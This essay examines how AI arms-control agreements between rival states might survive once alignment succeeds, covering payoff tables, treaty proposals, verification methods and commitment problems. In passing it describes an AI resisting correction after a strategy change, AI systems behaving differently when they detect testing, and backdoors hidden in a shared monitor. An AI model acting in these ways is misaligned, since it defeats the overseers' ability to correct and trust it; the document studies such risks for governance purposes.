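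Suppose a defence ministry trains an AI to pursue its current strategy. A new government changes the strategy, but the AI keeps pursuing the old one and resists correction. The ministry had static alignment and has now lost control. A government that understood this possibility would remain nervous about an AI that had so far behaved perfectly. It would have less to fear from a dynamically aligned AI, which would follow the change in strategy, but such an AI would also be more useful for carrying out a long plan against a rival.

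Governments may also disagree about whether a system is aligned. Current AI systems can often tell when researchers are testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result, so good test results don't prove that a system is aligned. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an aligned AI might not stay aligned, particularly if it had to compete with powerful misaligned systems. Each new generation of AI could therefore revive the fear of losing control, giving diplomats several chances to reach an agreement.

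The best reply is that governments' restraint depends on their confidence, which can change faster than the technology. In the table above, a fairly small reduction in risk makes both states switch to the powerful version. The two governments could also reach that point at different times, and the more confident one would start racing first. A gradual improvement in alignment could therefore end an agreement suddenly.

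False confidence in alignment might end the common interest before alignment is reliable. Rendall and colleagues compare this danger to nuclear deterrence, which many people trust because it has worked so far, but which Rendall and colleagues think is almost certain to fail eventually. A few years of obedient AI could create similar trust, and governments might then lose interest in restraint just before they built a system that their methods could not control. Since there is no single date when the common interest ends, negotiators may get more than one chance, but they can't assume that a chance will last until alignment is reliable.

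### Using aligned AI to keep an agreement

Alignment could also make agreements easier to reach. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help monitor arms control, reduce the misunderstandings that cause wars, and let countries make commitments they can't later break. Two governments that now refuse a deal because neither can check whether the other is complying might accept one if an AI could examine millions of computing records and report any secret training.

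An intent-aligned AI does what its operator wants. If Washington operates the monitor, Beijing should expect it to report whatever suits Washington. The two could build the monitor together, but each would worry that the other had hidden a backdoor, a flaw that lets someone who knows about it take control of the system. *Misalignment or misuse?* notes that someone might insert one during training without the AI being aware of it.

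An AI that does only a narrow job, such as comparing records in a way that both sides can repeat on their own computers, would require much less trust from each side. It might not need to be superintelligent, in which case governments could use it before anyone solved alignment. Aligned AI could also help a government keep a project secret, and nobody knows whether it would help inspectors or cheats more.

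Better monitoring would not restore the motive to hold back either. Two countries that would each rather race while the other holds back would still need penalties for breaking the agreement. But if alignment made reliable monitoring possible for the first time, an agreement backed by penalties might be easier to enforce than the earlier one, which relied on fear of losing control. The third premise would then be wrong about the prospects for agreement, even though it was right about the incentive to hold back.

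### When one state solves alignment first

If one country solves alignment before the other, it can hide the result, announce it without explaining the method, or share the method. The values from the worked example allow a rough comparison of these options. Suppose both countries had been holding back, and the discovery cuts the risk of extinction from the discoverer's project to 5 per cent while the risk from the rival's project stays at 50 per cent. If both race, each has an equal chance of being first.

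| What the discoverer does | What the rival does | Extinction risk | Value to discoverer | Value to rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the result and races in secret | Holds back | 5% | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Announces the result, keeps the method and races | Races | 27.5% | 0.525 | 0.345 |
| Shares the method freely and races | Races with the method | 5% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Shares the method in return for restraint | Holds back, as does the discoverer | 1% | 0.594 | 0.594 |

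A side that discovers how to align AI reliably does best to hide the method if it can keep the secret, because its rival will still fear losing control and leave it free to win. But a rival that suspects the truth will start racing without the method that would make its project safer. Inspectors or spies might discover the secret, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

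Announcing the result without sharing the method is the most dangerous choice in the table. The rival fears its own AI as much as before, but now expects the discoverer to race. Racing at a 50 per cent risk of extinction is worth 0.345 to the rival, while letting the discoverer win is worth 0.19. One country's success at alignment can therefore lead both to race.

Stafford and colleagues find something similar in their model. A state that is behind takes dangerous risks if losing would do it great harm and it still has a decent chance of winning with inferior technology. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so it becomes more careful. Helping a hostile and capable rival catch up may therefore reduce the danger. But a rival that is very weak or only moderately hostile was probably going to wait, and helping it could bring it into the race. Stafford and colleagues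 are wary of turning this into a general policy of closing or widening gaps, and think reducing enmity may work better.

#### Why a state might share its method

Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains when a rival loses control of superintelligence, so every state has a reason to share solutions to alignment. In the table, the discoverer gets 0.57 by sharing freely and 0.525 by announcing the result but keeping the method secret. Sharing helps because it makes the discoverer more likely to survive if its rival wins.

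The calculation assumes that sharing doesn't help the rival win. If alignment makes AI more useful, the method could also speed up the rival's project. A state that discovers the method and has an even chance of being first should still share it if its chance stays above about 44 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance, it should share only if its chance stays above about 89 per cent. Sharing is therefore least attractive to a state that is far ahead, even though Rendall and colleagues are right that such a state would be safer if its rival had the method.

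Sharing the alignment method without asking for anything in return removes the rival's reason for restraint, at least in this example, because the rival no longer has to fear that its own AI will escape. Both countries then prefer to race, though the chance of extinction is still lower than the 10 per cent that Carlsmith's example assigns to mutual restraint without the method. Giving up a treaty for this safer race is a good trade for someone who cares only about extinction, but much less attractive to someone who also fears war or domination.

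The discoverer could instead offer the method in return for limits on use, much like the exchange of discoveries for restraint in *The IAEA Solution*. With the values in the table, this trade is slightly better for both countries than free sharing. But once the rival has the method, each country can gain by breaking the deal, and the discoverer can't take the method back. The discoverer might do better to share future improvements in stages and stop if the rival cheats.

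Holding back the method as a bargaining chip also puts the discoverer at risk. If the rival refuses the terms and builds an unsafe AI, both may die. A threat never to share the method is therefore hard to believe, and the rival may wait for a free offer.

#### The nuclear-lock precedent

Rendall and colleagues support their case for sharing by citing the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States wanted to stop a Soviet officer from launching a weapon without permission, since Americans would be among the victims. Rendall and colleagues think that sharing alignment methods would similarly make everyone safer and signal a wish to avoid a race.

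The precedent shows that enemies can share safety technology when one side's accident threatens both, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would share alignment. A lock makes a weapon harder to use without permission, but doesn't make it more powerful. It may even slow the weapon's use in a war, so Stafford and colleagues treat installing locks as a trade-off between safety and military performance. Alignment often improves both, because an AI that follows instructions is safer for its owner and more effective as a weapon.

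Even locks on nuclear weapons might encourage some risk-taking. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, while worrying about "something foolish down the chain of command". A leader with good locks might feel able to put more weapons near the front. But Soviet restraint did not depend mainly on fear of a disobedient officer, so sharing the locks put little at risk. Sharing reliable alignment methods would put an AI agreement based on fear of losing control at much greater risk.

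Some alignment research may be safer to share with a rival than the rest. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that work on robustness, which keeps an AI's behaviour stable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs, may have no direct route to catastrophic misuse. A state could share ways to stop outsiders from hijacking an AI while keeping secret its methods for giving an AI complicated goals. This would still make a rival more confident in its systems, but it would give the rival less new power than sharing both would.

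### Whether to continue alignment research

If alignment removes a reason for restraint, researchers might wonder whether they should keep working on it. One alignment researcher, who wrote the forum scenario in which many people command order-following AIs, had this doubt. The researcher thinks the field can probably make AI follow a particular person's wishes, but was unsure whether to keep helping until the consequences were clearer.

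Carlsmith disagrees with people who want the AI safety community to abandon technical work and focus almost entirely on campaigning for restraint. He thinks the technical work is extremely worthwhile even if alignment proves difficult. The main purpose of slowing AI development is to give researchers more time to make it safe, and a pause achieves little if nobody uses that time. He especially wants researchers to learn how to build AI systems that can safely do alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow.

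This reply is convincing for a pause that ends when AI is safe, but it does not fully answer the worry about limits on AI use, which governments would still need after alignment succeeded. Someone with that worry might want to delay alignment until diplomats have finished negotiating.

The worked example suggests how strong the worry would have to be. Suppose that finishing alignment now would lead to a race with a 5 per cent risk of extinction, and that delaying it would give diplomats an even chance of a treaty that left a 10 per cent risk. Without a treaty, the rivals would race with Carlsmith's original risks, and people would have a 45 per cent chance of surviving. Someone who cared only about extinction should finish the research even if delay made a treaty certain, because the risk under the treaty would still be higher.

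Delay is worth considering only if the world after a race would be bad for most of the people who survived it. If the chance of a treaty is 50 per cent, delay is better when a world dominated by the winner would be worth less than about 62 per cent as much as a shared one. If the chance is only 10 per cent, that threshold falls to about 17 per cent. The two governments have agreed on little so far, so the case for delay requires either great confidence in diplomacy or a belief that domination would be very bad.

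These figures assume that the research would succeed. Research that made AI only safe enough for governments to use, while leaving a large risk of catastrophe, could do harm, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues. Deliberately delaying the work would also be hard. *Misalignment or misuse?* observes that companies want to align AI with their users because this makes their products more valuable. If the researchers who worried most about misuse stopped, companies would probably continue the work with others.

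*Misalignment or misuse?* focuses more on which kinds of research to pursue than on whether to stop. It examines common methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. A designer could use either to make an AI serve harmful goals. The developers of constitutional AI, a method in which a language model supplies the feedback, acknowledged that their work could make it easier to train harmful systems.

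The paper tentatively concludes that some influential alignment methods probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, to the extent they work. It suggests that more promising approaches are robustness, AI with goals limited in time and scope, and aligning AI with the interests of everyone it affects. But an AI built to serve everyone would need protection from its designers, who could retrain it.

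Governance can reduce the risk of both AI takeover and misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* suggests independent risk assessments before companies release AI, clearer liability for harm, and checks on who is using the most capable systems. A government could adopt these measures without waiting for a treaty, and they would still be useful if it solved alignment. They would do less to restrain the government, which could exempt its own military.

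Stafford and colleagues offer researchers two more practical options. Researchers could sometimes wait to share safety results until the results reduce the danger substantially, so that governments don't deploy a powerful system because of a small safety improvement. They could also work first on making weaker systems safe, which would give governments a reason to use those instead of more powerful and dangerous ones. This would help most if the weaker systems could do nearly everything governments wanted. Otherwise, a government in a close race would still be tempted to use the more powerful system.

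## What would have to be agreed

Governments that want an agreement to still matter after alignment succeeds would have to cover both AI that obeys and AI that might not. They would need three kinds of limit. Limits on development restrict what anyone may build, for example by capping the computing power used to train a model. Limits on use restrict what a state may do with AI it controls, such as attacking a rival's nuclear command systems. Limits on proliferation restrict who gets advanced AI or the means to build it, for example through controls on chip sales.

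Fear of losing control leads most directly to limits on development, because a government that thinks a system might escape wants nobody to build it. While a halt lasts, it also achieves what the other two kinds of limit are for, since no state can misuse or pass on a system that nobody has built. A halt can therefore look like a complete agreement even if it sets no rules on misuse or transfer for after it ends.

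Five proposals from 2025 and 2026 show how differently people have divided up the task.

- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, would halt progress towards superintelligence.
- The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025, would put large training runs under international oversight.
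- *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, combines the threat of sabotage with a programme of non-proliferation.
- William MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, which the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026, is a plan for negotiating the rules later.
- The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a recommended scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China slow development down together.

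| Proposal | Development | Use | Proliferation | What binds states once AI is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Bans large training runs and some research | Allows existing AI, on monitored chips | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Whatever leaders require before lifting the halt |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audits above a compute threshold, with power to pause | No direct limits | Audits of information security | Continued oversight of development |
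| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Threat of sabotage | Safeguards against malicious users, but no limits on states | Tracking of chips and protection of model weights | Controls on terrorists' access |
| MacAskill's convention | One-month pause | Left to the convention | Left to the convention | Whatever the convention adopts |
| Plan A | Ban on very rapid automated AI research, then a pause | Decided case by case | Many companies and countries at the frontier, but no new advanced open models | Mainly a balance of power |

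### Halts that end when AI is safe

Since at least 2023, people have drafted AI treaties that would end once AI is safe. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would restrict the most powerful systems until experts and policymakers were confident that developers could build and deploy them safely. It borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that convention has no end date. States banned chemical weapons because of what armies do with them, even though armies can control them well enough. A treaty that ends once AI is safe has no equivalent ban on AI that people can control but could use to do harm.

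The MIRI draft is much more detailed. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Two open models from 2025 exceeded the proposed limit: training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as the ban would allow, and training gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. The MIRI researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities.

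Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) outside a monitored facility. Running at half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. So someone with a small private cluster could break the rules, but only slowly.

Better algorithms would soon change that. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in just over four years a developer could match a system at the banned threshold with a week's run on those 16 chips, which would stay below the lower threshold. The draft therefore also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Its authors dislike restricting research but see no way to avoid it.

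The draft leaves open when the halt would end. Leaders might wait for alignment research to have a record of success over many years, for strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and for a single AI project that the whole world could monitor. They might also require progress on unemployment, concentrated power and the risk of war. This is a better answer than the one from 2023, because the halt could continue even after alignment became reliable. But the draft makes these conditions optional, and "strong controls on misuse" names a problem without setting a rule that anyone could follow. A government in a hurry to use obedient AI could declare its existing controls strong enough.

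Much would depend on who decides when the halt ends. If it continued until both the United States and China had approved rules on use, a state that wanted to deploy obedient AI would have to bargain for the other's consent. If it ended as soon as a panel of scientists declared AI safe, that state would only have to wait for the panel. The first arrangement gives each side a veto when it most needs one, although the veto is worth little if the other side can withdraw from the agreement.

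### Controls that do not depend on alignment

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would make oversight permanent, so good news about alignment would not end it. Developers working above a compute threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, security and governance, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. This oversight might not restrain much, however, because a model that follows orders perfectly could pass a safety audit and then be supplied directly to an army.

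Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to keep powerful AI from terrorists by treating advanced chips like fissile material, which means knowing where they are and stopping smugglers. They also want companies to protect model weights from theft and refuse dangerous requests, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens. These controls would still make sense once AI is aligned, but they do not restrict the great powers, whose behaviour towards each other depends on the threat of sabotage.

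### Leaving the rules for later

MacAskill's plan leaves the rules for later. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month once AI reached a certain threshold. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when that had happened. During the pause, the United States would host a convention to draft several treaties. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggressive acts such as stealing model weights.

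The proposed agenda covers most of what a treaty on obedient AI would need. Delegates would discuss whether many or few should hold superintelligence, how to control new weapons, how to preserve democracy once armies no longer need soldiers, and who may claim resources in space. MacAskill wants the threshold to come before any country is far more powerful than the rest, while ordinary threats still work. He also wants it to come late enough that politicians can see what is coming and delegates can use AI to help them think.

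The pause fits the timing argument badly in one respect. It would ideally come before AI posed a serious risk of takeover, so governments would be negotiating while losing control was still a fear about the future. MacAskill relies instead on the pause requiring little sacrifice. The United States would keep its lead if that lead were well over a month, and it would face less risk of theft or attack. He also expects leaders to feel uneasy because they might lose their own positions in an explosion of new technology.

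A month is very short for such an agenda, since negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade. MacAskill replies that people would do much of the drafting beforehand, as they do for a new constitution. He thinks the best alternative is to pass substantive rules as soon as possible, and that a planned convention would encourage that too. He also raises the objection that the treaties would have no force if the United States soon had all the power. Delegates could respond by requiring that further development go through an international project, but they would have to win that concession within the month.

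Plan A is a scenario in which a deal between the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained its four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments would ban explosive progress by automated AI researchers, make companies publish how they train their models, let other companies and countries catch up, and arrange for new data centres to be destroyed if the deal collapsed. In the mid-2030s, they would pause at AI that outperforms top human experts, and could extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

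To make new data centres easy to destroy, the United States would build its own in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. Neither could defend them against its rival next door, so each would wreck its own equipment rather than let the other capture it. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the plan, calls openness about research the main mechanism for deciding on rules, and describes a system in which everyone can see what everyone else is doing and then argue about it.

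*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is only half of an agreement. It quotes a passage from the scenario in which a Chinese company finds a breakthrough method for AI that keeps learning after deployment. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not, so the American president and Xi Jinping shout at each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. Countries normally sign agreements to replace such contests with a procedure, and the critic doubts that either government would expose its economy to destruction without knowing how disputes would be settled. One of the scenario's authors replied that openness and deterrence would still improve significantly on the present, and invited better proposals. This is a fair defence of Plan A as a way to slow AI down, but a weaker defence of its use limits, because once AI is aligned, regulators who disagree could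 no longer appeal to a shared danger.

*AI 2040 Plan A* is less definite about what happens in 2040, when superintelligence arrives. In the discussion of the plan, one author wrote that by then people should mostly be handing problems over to the AIs, if the AIs are philosophically competent enough, and admitted that making them so may be very hard. The epilogue also gives every person a tradable share of resources in space. Before superintelligence arrives, the main protection is that many companies and countries would have reached the same level, so none could easily dominate. A balance of power like this doesn't require an agreement to forbid particular uses of AI, but it gives more companies and countries obedient AI.

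### A clause for the day AI becomes safe

In the essay on the rival AI deployment problem, two states would negotiate once one of them seemed likely to be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. Their agreement would have two main clauses. The first would forbid deployment until the system was provably aligned, and the second would settle what the system was for. The essay predicts broad support for the first clause and says that people who work on AI risk have paid far less attention to the second.

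The essay calls this negotiation a "short reflection". The name plays on the "long reflection", an idea of MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord in which humanity takes its time to decide what future it wants. In most versions, the thinking happens after deployment. The essay argues that states would have to do some of it beforehand, because a state that dislikes its rival's goals may not wait to see them carried out.

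Some goals would be easy to accept, such as finding new drugs or making solar power cheaper. Others, such as spreading a totalitarian ideology, would be unacceptable to nearly everyone except their supporters. Many fall in between. Research in fundamental physics might lead to new energy sources or new weapons, and a system that can deflect asteroids has military uses. Even preventing global catastrophes would be contentious, since an AI with that goal might interfere with a country's armed forces or watch its citizens.

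#### Forbidden uses

Negotiators might therefore do better to ban particular acts than to approve general goals. Two states could promise never to use advanced AI to disable each other's nuclear forces, manipulate each other's elections or seize each other's territory. Each could want that protection without sharing the other's view of a good society. The list would omit any acts nobody had thought of, so the treaty would also need a way to add them later.

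#### Who may hold such systems

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a single Multinational AGI Consortium and a global cap on training compute. A single project would be easier to watch than dozens, and other countries could share in running it, but whoever captured it would control all of the most advanced AI. Having many separate holders would make capture less damaging but raise the chance that one of them attacks the others. The MIRI researchers warn that without an agreement, control of an aligned superintelligence might rest with between one and ten people. Naming the permitted countries would not prevent this, so an agreement would also have to specify which institutions within each country could give the system orders.

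#### Access and shared benefits

States that gave up advanced AI would want something in return. The MIRI draft suggests offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, makes distributing AI's benefits one of its three goals, alongside reducing global risks and making legitimate joint decisions.

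However, sharing can undermine limits on proliferation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear technology, and some of that technology is useful for making bombs. India, which never joined the treaty, conducted its first nuclear test with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by sharing money, medicines or the model's answers to questions while keeping the model itself under guard. Recipients would then depend on the holder's continued goodwill, so they might reasonably ask for an income or a stock of equipment that nobody could switch off.

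#### A joint decision on deployment

Somebody also has to decide whether AI is safe, and neither government would be a neutral judge. A state that had fallen behind could keep denying that its rival's system was safe, while the leader could declare its own system safe too early. Independent scientists could assess the technical evidence, but they would have no special authority over military decisions. The treaty could let them judge whether a system is safe and require both governments to agree on whether an army should have it.

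Negotiators could also have the use limits take effect at signature and cover any system above a certain level of capability, however safe it was. The limits would have no effect at first, since no such system would exist yet. A later finding that AI was safe would then lift the halt on development and leave the rest of the treaty in place. The drawback is that negotiators would have to write rules for machines whose abilities they could only guess at, which is much of MacAskill's reason for waiting.

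### What inspectors could check

To check a limit on AI development, inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared large computing projects are what it claims and that it has no undeclared ones. Both checks are feasible in principle because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and the chips need buildings, power and cooling.

#### Finding the chips

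The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how much satellite images can reveal about the construction and operation of data centres when public information is incomplete. Satellite imaging needs no permission from the country being observed, but it cannot show what the chips inside a data centre are computing. The MIRI draft would combine satellite images with records of chip sales, monitoring of power use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Because only a few companies make chips, tracking new ones is easier than finding existing ones.

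According to 80,000 Hours, about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The remaining 1 per cent of computing power could still matter. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, reports an estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power. In the Plan A scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so 0.5 per cent would be a million. If they worked together perfectly, they could reach the MIRI draft's banned threshold in under 20 minutes.

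How dangerous a secret project would be depends on what everyone else is doing. Under a strict halt, it could pass everyone simply by continuing to work, whereas under Plan A it would struggle to catch up because the legal projects keep advancing with far more chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* still estimates a risk of around 20 per cent that a secret project would overtake Plan A's legal ones, or come close enough to force them to act sooner than they otherwise would.

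#### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to tell permitted work from forbidden work. The MIRI draft would first give them continuous physical access, and later add tamper-resistant devices on the chips to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only methods on an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest someone had been doing banned research. Interviews would help too, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

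*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that it is difficult to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that a state would still have to trust the original declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes, and trust its rival not to use inspections for spying. It adds that Plan A's own assessment describes important parts of the work, such as physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track.

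Openness about research would make cheating easier to spot, but would also help cheats and terrorists. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives the following rough estimates of the trade-off.

| Policy on research | Progress in AI that secret projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish their training methods | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors publish agreed findings | 24% | 40% |
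| Isolated auditors report almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The author prefers the first policy because better-informed regulators and many competing companies seem worth the extra leakage. That choice makes most sense in a plan where other countries are already meant to catch up. Negotiators who wanted to limit proliferation would have more reason to choose the second policy, even though outsiders would see less of what was going on.

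AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* identifies a similar weakness in the plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. States can't deter a rival's project by threatening to sabotage it unless they can see how far it has got, which the essay argues is harder than the three acknowledge. Counting a rival's chips shows how much computing it could do, but not whether its researchers have just found a much better algorithm.

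#### Checking the use of a finished model

Use limits are harder still to check. The same model on the same chips can design a vaccine or plan a cyberattack, and the building's power use doesn't differ enough to show which. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities, have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so they could run a very capable model of this size, though not for millions of users at once.

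The system in the draft is designed to stop training. If a developer had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control its use, which would take more invasive measures, according to the draft. This is a practical reason to agree early that doesn't depend on anyone's fear. Before dangerous models exist, inspectors can concentrate on large training runs, but afterwards they also have to worry about every copy of those models.

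The most direct method is to read the model's inputs and outputs. In Plan A, governments could do this by tapping the optical cables in data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that if the whole economy runs on AI, this would let governments watch almost everything people do. The plan promises some users that companies will keep no record of their requests, but the strongest version of this promise covers at most the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, while use with no such promise is capped at 100 billion. The paper also finds nothing that would force either government to honour the promise. Governments would be least willing to expose their armed forces, which are the users a rival most wants to check. An inspector who could confirm that an army's AI was not planning a forbidden attack would also learn which attacks it was planning.

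The essay on rival deployment suggests some less intrusive checks. A rival could inspect the training data to check that a supposedly medical system had not been trained on weapons physics or thousands of war games. This works best for narrow systems, since a general one would learn a lot of physics anyway, and its owner could train it further after the inspectors left. Interviews with staff might reveal inconsistencies, and governments could shelter each other's whistleblowers. Western intelligence agencies largely missed the Soviet biological weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s until defectors revealed it. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning such weapons, but the treaty did not provide for routine inspections.

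The essay also suggests adapting the code locks used on nuclear weapons so that two states would each hold a key to certain large computing facilities. Neither could start a major project there without the other, and either could stop one in progress. This would prevent some forbidden uses without relying on anyone to detect them, and it would leave much less to interpretation than a promise about goals. But either state could also shut down part of the other's economy during an unrelated dispute, so governments would probably accept the locks only at a few of the largest facilities. A copy of the model running elsewhere would not need the keys, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips. The essay leaves open whether any combination of these methods would be enough.

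## Whether an agreement would outlast the fear that produced it

The most serious objection to the timing argument is that solving alignment would remove a state's reason to keep a treaty as well as its reason to sign one. The best answer is that breaking a treaty is riskier than declining to sign one, because a state that cheats may lose trade that has come to depend on the treaty and provoke a rival that is ready to respond. Whether this answer works depends on how severe those consequences would be.

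### Deals that one side will later want to break

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. One reason is that each side hides its strength and resolve. The other is the commitment problem, which arises because nobody can force a state to keep its promises.

His model of preventive war shows how this works, and the numbers here are illustrative. Two states divide something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's share at 90 per cent of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. State B has an even chance of winning a war now, but state A is growing, and from next year A would win 70 per cent of the time. Each side loses 2 by fighting. An even split for ever is worth 5 to each, and a war now only 3. But once A is stronger it can demand 90 per cent,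 because B would do no better by fighting. Even if A gave B everything this year, B could expect only 1.9 in total, which is less than the 3 it expects from a war now. B therefore attacks, though both states would have preferred the even split.

In general, B attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight that both states put on next year, and c is B's cost of war. In the example, the left side is 0.13 and the right side 0.02.

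A's promise fails only because A's position will change, even though nobody lies or misjudges anything and A's motives stay the same. Fearon's historical example is Russia before 1914. Russian leaders might have liked to promise not to exploit their growing army in the Balkans, which could have calmed Austria-Hungary and Germany. But everyone could see that a stronger Russia would push harder, so the promise wasn't worth proposing.

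An AI treaty can face the commitment problem Fearon describes, even though his states only become stronger or weaker, while alignment changes what states want to do. Their underlying motives can stay the same. A government may always have wanted both survival and dominance, and alignment lets it seek dominance without risking survival. Its rival can see this coming, just as Austria could see Russia growing. Powell (2006) argues that the commitment problems Fearon describes share one basic mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. If one state solves alignment well before its rival, the rival may face such a shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state builds superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of commitment problems.

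States often keep agreements because they expect to deal with each other again, and cheating would lose them future cooperation. Fearon explains that this may fail when the stakes are high enough, using the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of meeting again doesn't deter either of them, because the victim won't be there to retaliate. An AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage would create the same problem.

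Some deals are still worth making when states foresee the end of their common interest. While racing is still dangerous, a halt is worth having even if everyone expects it to end once AI is safe. Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two states facing only a stag hunt would fail to cooperate, since they could simply talk. Promises about what happens afterwards are harder to rely on. A state should give up very little today in return for a rival's promise not to use obedient AI against it, unless something will make the rival keep that promise.

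### What cheating would have to cost

In the worked example, once alignment has reduced the risk of rushing to 5 per cent, rushing alone is worth 0.95 and mutual restraint 0.594. For the agreement to hold, the expected penalty for cheating must therefore exceed 0.356. Before alignment, with Carlsmith's risks, no penalty was needed because rushing alone was worth only 0.50.

The rival can impose part of this loss by resuming the race. If it discovers the cheating early enough to have an even chance of winning, the cheat gets 0.57 from a mutual race instead of 0.95, a loss of 0.38. The threat is credible because racing gives the rival 0.57, while holding back gives it 0.19. If there is no other penalty, the chance of timely detection must exceed 0.356/0.38, or about 94 per cent. An additional penalty F, which the cheat incurs only if detected, lowers the required chance to 0.356/(0.38 + F).

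| Additional penalty on detection | Chance of detection needed if a shared order is worth 0.6 | Chance needed if it is worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 46% | 20% |

On a scale where dominating the world is worth 1, raising the value of a shared order from 0.6 to 0.8 does slightly more to make an agreement last than adding a penalty of 0.4 for breaking it. It is hard to think of a penalty that large, so negotiators may do better to improve life under the agreement.

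#### Leaving openly

A state that can withdraw does not need to cheat. If it withdrew, its rival would restart at once. With an even chance of winning, the state that left would have an expected payoff of 0.57, slightly less than the 0.594 it gave up. But it would gain by leaving if it thought its chance of winning was above about 53 per cent, and two confident governments could both believe that about themselves. If a shared order were worth 0.8, the threshold would rise to about 79 per cent.

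Most arms treaties allow withdrawal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly set out what happens when one state wants to leave. Finke recommends an AI agreement that lasts for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development can proceed. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

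A government that had solved alignment might call this an extraordinary circumstance that justified leaving the treaty. Its case would be weaker under the general law of treaties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if, among other conditions, the parties did not foresee the change. Negotiators who had agreed on limits for using AI once it became safe would have foreseen it. They could also write into the treaty that progress on alignment is not grounds for leaving. But a government determined to leave could cite another reason, and no court could stop it.

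Finke argues that states want a plausible way out of an agreement because their view of AI may change quickly, and that a state with no legal way to leave is more likely to violate the agreement. Requiring a long notice period is probably better than prohibiting withdrawal, because it lets a state leave but gives its rival time to prepare.

### Where the cost could come from

Katzke and Futerman doubt that promises backed by penalties can do much, because they think no realistic commitment between states could change the relative payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. They rely instead on verification, which is enough in a stag hunt. Once alignment is solved, detected violations must also lead to consequences that hurt the violator.

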